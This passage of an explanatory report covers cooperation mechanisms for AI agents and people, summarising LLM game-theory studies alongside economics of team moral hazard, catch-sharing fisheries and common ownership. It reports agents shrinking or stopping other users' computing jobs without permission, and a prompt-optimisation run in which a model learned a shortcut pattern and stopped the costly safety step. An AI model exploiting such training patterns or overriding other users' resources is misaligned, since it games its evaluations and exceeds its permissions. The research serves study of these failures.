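Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models three times, which gave more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. The researchers couldn't run this test for reputation.

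| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | All, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 | |
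| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time except in the public goods game, and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

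Tewolde and colleagues proved that every mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although the version of reputation with less history meets a weaker standard. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the models behaved. With reputation, the models were *less* likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. All the models except the Gemini ones also defected in at least half of their first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, so many players had a bad reputation from the start.

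Contracts outperformed mediation mainly because of the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use a mediator even when it would have helped them, whereas models accepted the winning contract most of the time. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random to remain unpredictable. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than several other models because it was sometimes too generous to players that defected. Scores can exceed 1 because a model can receive payments from others on top of its earnings in the game.

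In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did, compared with 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Trust Game was harder, and although Claude's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium 83 per cent of the time, the other models' contracts did so only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

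The difficulty may come from needing different payments in different situations. If the second player must pay the investor 11 for keeping all the returns, sharing gives the second player 10 and keeping gives 9, so cooperation is an equilibrium. But if the investor doesn't invest, the second player gets 2 from choosing to share and 4 from choosing to keep. A contract that makes sharing the better choice in every case needs another payment of more than 2 for that situation. Even so, these games have at most 16 outcomes each, so a contract can list a payment for every outcome. That would be impossible in a game like Harvest.

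In CoopEval, selection pushed the average close to 1 with repetition, mediation or contracts, and lowered it when there was no mechanism. But the groups had only two or three players, and selection could choose among only six models. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, where users also played repeated games, cooperation collapsed in groups of 64 when users copied whoever earned more. It remains untested whether models could write and agree on payment contracts in groups much larger than CoopEval's, where each player also has more to gain by leaving the payments to others.

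## Where sharing reward fails: hidden effort, unshared costs and outsiders

Reward exchange gives a villager a stake in the neighbour's harvest, but it also leaves them with a smaller share of their own. That matters when harvesting takes work, because each villager shares the wood but still bears all the tiredness from their own harvest.

Suppose a villager can plant saplings that will add 1.5 units of wood to their own harvest, and dislikes the work as much as losing 1 unit. Without a contract, they plant and come out half a unit ahead. Under a contract that gives a neighbour 40 per cent of their wood, they would keep only 0.9 units of the extra harvest, which isn't enough to make up for the work, so they don't plant. The neighbour then misses out on the other 0.6 units.

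The problem disappears if the villagers share the cost as well. Suppose the villager instead hires someone to plant for 1 unit of wood and deducts the wage before sharing. After the wage, the harvest grows by half a unit, of which the villager keeps 0.3. The villager now gains from planting as long as they keep any share of the harvest.

The formula for *s*\* also assumes that agents share the cost of helping. That is true when a villager gives up wood to help. If helping takes effort instead, the villager bears all of *c*, and helping pays only when

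$$\frac{1-s}{n-1}\,b > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad s < 1-\frac{c(n-1)}{b}.$$

The table shows the largest proportion agents can keep when an act costs 1 and brings the others 3 in total.

| Agents | Cost shared | Cost not shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 43% | Impossible |

With five agents, an agent is no better off for helping, even if everyone gives away their whole reward. Dividing reward equally resolves every social dilemma when the costs are part of the reward, but here it fails with as few as three agents.

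Most of the learning agents described earlier avoid this problem. An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup gives up apples it could have picked, and apples are part of the reward that agents share. People's effort usually isn't part of the reward they share. Neither is the computing time that one company's AI agent uses to help another's, unless someone deducts it before the reward is shared.

Unshared effort is also a reason to share no more of the reward than necessary. With two villagers, each must keep less than 75 per cent of their wood to have a reason not to overlog, and more than 67 per cent to have a reason to plant, so keeping 70 per cent achieves both. With ten villagers, each must keep less than 25 per cent to have a reason not to overlog, so no single proportion achieves both.

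### Why no division of output works

Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, after Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. A team produces something together, and everyone can see the total output but not how hard each member worked. Each member bears the cost of their own effort. A member who receives a share α of the output therefore works only if

$$\alpha\times\text{added output} > \text{cost of effort},$$

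although the team as a whole gains whenever the added output exceeds the cost. If a task adds 4 units and costs 3 units' worth of effort, neither of two equal partners will do it, because each would receive only 2.

Suppose members can choose how hard to work. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the team's output, and supplying *a* units lowers a member's own payoff by *a*²/2, so work gets harder the more of it they do. The team gains most when every member supplies 1 unit, but a member who receives 1/*n* of the output supplies only 1/*n* of a unit.

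| Members | Effort per member | Team's gain, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |

A more complicated rule for dividing the output can't solve the problem. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. At the best level of effort, a member's last bit of work adds output worth exactly as much as the effort it takes. If somebody works slightly less and saves effort worth one penny, the output also falls by about one penny. To deter this, the team must cut the slacker's pay by at least a penny. But nobody knows who slacked, so a team of *n* members has to cut everyone's pay by at least a penny, or at least *n* pence in all. Their total pay can fall by only about one penny, because they always divide exactly what they have produced. The proof covers rules with sudden jumps in pay as well as smooth ones.

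The team can prevent slacking if it is willing to give up some output. In the example with two members, the best output is 2, and each member's effort costs 0.5. Suppose each receives 0.9 if the output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. A member who slacks off saves at most 0.5 and loses 0.9, so both work. Their pay totals 1.8, which leaves 0.2 of the output undistributed.

This scheme also has an equilibrium in which nobody works, because if one member does nothing, the other would have to supply 2 units of effort, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9. And if the output comes to 1.9, the members will want to divide it rather than throw it away, so they need someone else to take it from them. Holmstrom gave this job to a principal, such as the owner of a firm, and argued that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. But an owner who keeps all the output after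 a near miss profits from the team's failure.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. But their dislike of risk can make it possible to get the best effort without giving up any output. Rasmusen proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. The fines go to the member who escapes, so the team still divides everything, but risk-averse members work to avoid the lottery.

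Agents that exchange reward also distribute exactly what they earn. If they divide it equally and each bears its own effort costs, they face the same problem as Holmstrom's team. If each keeps more than an equal share of what it earns, its final reward depends on individual earnings, which reveal more about effort than the total does. Rewarding particular actions can also solve the problem, provided somebody can see who did the work.

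### Paying to warn another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models will do costly work that mainly benefits another agent. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, two agents each have to choose one of several options. The options have visible point values, but one is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In one example, an agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2 points. The first is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8. The game has three stages:

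1. Each agent either answers an easy question, which earns 0.35, or pays a fee (normally 0.10) to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe.
2. An agent that paid can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent chooses one of its own options. The right choice earns 0.15, and both agents get a further 0.50 if both choose correctly.

If agents always send and follow warnings, and choose wrongly without one, the payoffs are:

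| | Partner pays the fee | Partner answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays the fee** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent answers the question** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a risky Stag Hunt, because paying is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 90 per cent likely to pay too. When the fee is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. It still doesn't meet Willis and colleagues' definition, because an agent that pays alone lowers the pair's total.

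One of Malenfant's experiments removed the uncertainty about the partner. A scripted partner always paid, sent a correct warning and followed any warning it received. If the model paid, the team was certain to succeed, and if it didn't, the team was certain to fail. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share α. To get that share, it had to give up the 0.35 for the easy question and pay the fee *k*. Paying was therefore in its own interest when

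$$\alpha > 0.35 + k .$$

Malenfant tested 67 combinations of fee and share, with 45 decisions for each, and told the models to go by their own payoff. Paying the fee always increased the pair's total reward, even when it lowered the model's own. With a fee of 0.10, for example, a model that follows the instruction should pay once its share exceeds 0.45.

| Model | Average error in predicted switching point | Paid when it would lose 0.05 | Paid when it would gain 0.05 | Paid, all losing cases |
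|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switch | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | No switch | 99.8% | 100% | 97.9% |

Some models helped the other agent at a loss to themselves even though they could identify which action earned more. When Malenfant asked them, every model answered correctly at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Fable 5 typically acknowledged that answering the easy question would earn it 0.05 more, then said it would not trade the other agent's safety for a small gain.

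Claude Opus 4.8's small average error is misleading on its own. The model switched close to the predicted point, but it paid more often when it stood to lose a lot than when it stood to lose 0.05. An agent with a fixed weight *w* on its partner's reward would pay more often when it stood to lose less. At the highest fee, 0.40, a model with no share in the team's success loses 0.75 by paying while its partner gains 1.15, so it would pay only if *w* were above 0.65. It would pay at a far lower *w* if it stood to lose only 0.05. Opus's written reasons suggest that it usually followed its own payoff near the switching point, but that a concern about unsafe choices sometimes overrode this, more often when the conflict was larger.

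In the full game, two copies of the same model played each other, and both had to get through all three stages. The table shows how often three of the models paid.

| Fee | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 0% |

Fable 5 had almost always paid at a loss with the scripted partner, but in the full game it stopped paying as soon as the fee became substantial. With the scripted partner, a model knew that paying would prevent an unsafe choice. In the full game, paying helped only if the model then wrote a usable warning and the other copy followed it, and the team's reward also depended on the other copy paying. Fable 5 was bad at these later steps. Even when information was free, it asked for it 56 per cent of the time,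 but useful information reached the other agent only 6 per cent of the time, and the team never succeeded at any fee. About half of its responses were in the wrong format. Its behaviour in the full game therefore isn't good evidence that it cared less about the other agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol changed in the opposite direction. It never paid at a loss with the scripted partner, but in the full game it paid 70 per cent of the time at a fee of 0.30, where a selfish agent would refuse whatever its partner did. At that fee, two agents that both pay earn the same as two that both refuse. Sol may have been comparing both paying with neither paying, much like the moral agents in Alger and Weibull's model.

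Larger groups made the game harder because everyone had to choose correctly for the team to succeed. In groups of ten, Sol still contributed 96 per cent of the time, and the whole team succeeded in 69 per cent of games. Ten independent agents that were each right 96 per cent of the time would have succeeded in about 66 per cent, so occasional mistakes explain most of the failures. Opus contributed 90 per cent of the time in pairs but only 15 per cent in groups of ten, and its teams of six or more never succeeded.

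Rewarding a team for its results can also lead agents to stop making the costly effort. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the rate at which it paid for information fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. In the training games, the unsafe option always had the most points, so the new instructions were to choose the option with the second-most. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the unsafe option had the fewest points.

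Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards an agent for what its own effort adds. It generates versions of a game that look identical but have different unsafe options, then replays each one with and without the agent paying for information. The agent gets credit only if paying improves the result, after costs, in every version. With instructions developed this way, Muse paid and succeeded in every game, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B's teams succeeded 42 per cent of the time under the original pattern. CREDIT avoids the problem in Holmstrom's team by replaying a game in a simulator to measure one agent's contribution, which a real team usually can't do.

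### When the problem isn't selfishness

Agents that serve different people can also fail for reasons that sharing reward wouldn't fix. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everybody. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. No scenario had enough for everyone to get all they wanted.

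The table shows how well two Claude models did in three of the settings. The figures are percentages of the best possible value, except at the clinic, where they show how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
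| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

A single agent that serves everybody has no reason to favour one user, much like an agent in a group that shares all its reward. It also sees everyone's requests and doesn't need to coordinate with other agents. Comparing it with the teams changes all three conditions at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from conflicting interests. The researchers' attempts to fix the teams are more informative, because each agent still served its own user.

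With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the code queue, telling the agents and a leader which changes mattered most, and having the leader drop the last one, raised both models to 97 per cent of the best value.

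At the clinic, agents often had the facts but didn't act on them. When patients' information arrived over several calls, Opus 5's teams failed to book some urgent patients properly. In 80 per cent of these cases, an agent eventually knew everything relevant about the patient. Instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised joint success to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the single agent's, though the single agent did not have these instructions.

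In group orders and bookings, agents often completed the purchase before reading the message that contained the request. Somebody had sent the request to the purchasing agent in at least 94 per cent of completed cases, but the agent had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in an ordinary rerun. A larger stake in the other user's satisfaction might have given the agent a reason to wait, but the agent still wouldn't have known what was in the unread message.

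Some of the remaining failures look like conflicts of interest. Even when they could see the request, agents honoured it only 56 to 68 per cent of the time, and in most team episodes at least one agent made an edit that went against it. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. However, episodes with such interference usually had higher total value than others in the same scenario. Taking resources from another user can benefit the group if that user's job matters less, so this behaviour isn't necessarily defection.

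### When weaker incentives help

Sharing reward makes Holmstrom's team members work too little, but the same loss of motivation can be useful among people who fish from a common stock, because they often fish too much. *Output sharing in partnerships as a common pool resource management instrument* (Schott, Buckley and colleagues, 2007) proposes dividing fishers into partnerships that share their catch equally. In a partnership of the right size, the temptation to leave the fishing to one's partners exactly offsets the temptation to overfish.

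Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, in *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*, describe a laboratory game with 12 participants, who never heard it described as fishing. Each has 28 units of effort. A unit spent elsewhere earns 3.25. If the participants spend a total of *X* units on fishing, the catch is worth

$$32.5X-0.09375X^2,$$

and each participant's catch is proportional to their effort. The group earns most when *X* is 156, but selfish participants spend 24 units each, or 288 in all.

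Suppose total effort is at the best level, 156 units, with 13 from each participant. One more unit adds 16.7 to the catch of whoever supplies it but only 3.25 to the total, because everyone else catches less. Since a unit earns only 3.25 elsewhere, participants fishing for themselves will keep increasing their effort.

If the participants are instead split into three partnerships of four, one more unit of effort adds 13 to a partnership's catch, and the participant who supplies it gets a quarter of that, or 3.25. The unit would earn the same elsewhere, so nobody gains by fishing more. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other group sizes. The last column compares the income that fishing adds, beyond what the same effort would earn elsewhere, with the most it could add.

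| Participants per partnership | Total effort | Gain from fishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 28% |
| 2 | 238 | 73% |
| 3 | 194 | 94% |
| 4 | 156 | 100% |
| 6 | 92 | 83% |
| 12 | 0 | 0% |

If all twelve share one catch, nobody fishes. The first unit of effort brings in 32.5, but whoever supplies it gets only a twelfth of that, about 2.7, and could have earned 3.25 elsewhere.

The partnerships work because members share the catch but not the cost of fishing. If four partners also pooled what they earned elsewhere, each partnership would act like one large fisher competing with two others. Total effort would rise to 234, and the gain from fishing would fall to 75 per cent of the best possible. Sharing both the catch and the costs gives the best result here only if all twelve participants share with one another.

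The experiments matched these predictions closely. Buckley and colleagues combined new sessions with some from Schott's earlier experiment, giving four sessions of 12 people under each set of rules. They also tested letting participants talk through a chat window before each round. The table shows average total effort, where 156 is best.

| | No chat | Chat within partnerships | Chat among all 12 |
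|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 284 | | 263 |
| Same partners every round | 150 | 228 | 165 |
| New partners every round | 153 | 187 | 169 |

Sharing the catch reduced overfishing far more than letting everyone talk did. But when partners could talk to each other, they agreed to stop slacking, and their total effort rose almost to 234, the level expected if each partnership acted as one fisher. Changing partners every round made such agreements harder. When people chatted within a fixed group but shared their catch with partners from outside it, effort was 167, close to the best level. So the scheme depends on partners being unable to coordinate, which may be hard to arrange in a real fishing village.

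*Experimental Departures from Self-Interest When Competing Partnerships Share Output* (Cherry, Salant and Uler, 2013) also found that partnerships changed people's effort in the direction the theory predicts. When effort differed from the predicted amount, it was always closer than predicted to the level best for the group.

Fishers may have another reason to share. Suppose two fishers each have an equal chance of catching 10 tonnes or nothing in a season, and their luck is independent. If they split their catches, each one's chance of ending up with nothing falls from a half to a quarter, while the average stays at 5 tonnes. *Revenue-sharing clubs provide economic insurance and incentives for sustainability* (Tilman, Levin and Watson, 2018) models clubs that pool revenue in this way. In the model, a club can last and improve the management of the stock if its members value this insurance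 more than the extra income they could get by overharvesting. The insurance is worth little if a bad season hits every member at once.

According to Buckley and colleagues, some Japanese fishing enterprises pool their catch and divide the revenue equally. Their members consistently catch more per unit of effort than others in the same fishery and area who don't pool. We would expect this if pooling reduces overfishing, but fishers who agree to pool may also differ in other ways, such as being better organised.

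The way fishers share may also affect how much they catch. In Tonga, fishermen from 'Uiha share within fixed groups, while those from Lofanga share informally within changing ones and catch significantly more per unit of effort. The comparison fits the laboratory results for partners who can talk to each other, though the two communities may differ in other ways.

### When rivals share their profits

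Agents that share reward have no reason to help anyone outside the agreement, such as the customers of two competing firms that exchange profits.

Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. The table shows what happens if each firm keeps a given proportion of its profit and gives the rest to the other. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

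| Proportion kept | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 67% | 5.14 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Sharing profits raises the firms' total profit by up to 4 and costs their customers up to 14. If the firms divide their profits equally, they charge as much as a monopoly would, without agreeing on a price. The contract resolves a social dilemma between the firms but leaves the firms and customers, taken together, worse off.

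Rival firms can be in a similar position without a contract if the same investors own both. An investor with equal stakes in two airlines gains nothing when one takes passengers from the other by cutting fares, and loses if fares fall overall. A manager who acts for shareholders who also own part of the rival would put some weight on the rival's profit. If every shareholder held equal stakes in both airlines, that weight would be 1, the same as the weight on the manager's own airline's profit.

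In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu looked for this effect in the US airline industry, where large investment companies hold shares in several competing airlines. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners.

Other economists dispute that common ownership caused the higher fares. The study's measure of common ownership combines investors' stakes in the airlines on a route with each airline's share of that route's passengers. Market shares depend on fares and demand, so the measure can rise and fall with fares even if ownership has no effect on them. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reanalysed the data and concluded that the correlation with fares came from the market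 shares rather than from who owned or controlled the airlines.

It is also unclear how the investors' interests would influence the people who set fares. An airline's managers may care more about their own pay and careers than about their shareholders' other investments, and a fund with a small stake in each of hundreds of companies has little reason to oversee ticket prices. But under a reward-sharing contract, the firm that makes the decision directly receives part of its rival's profit.
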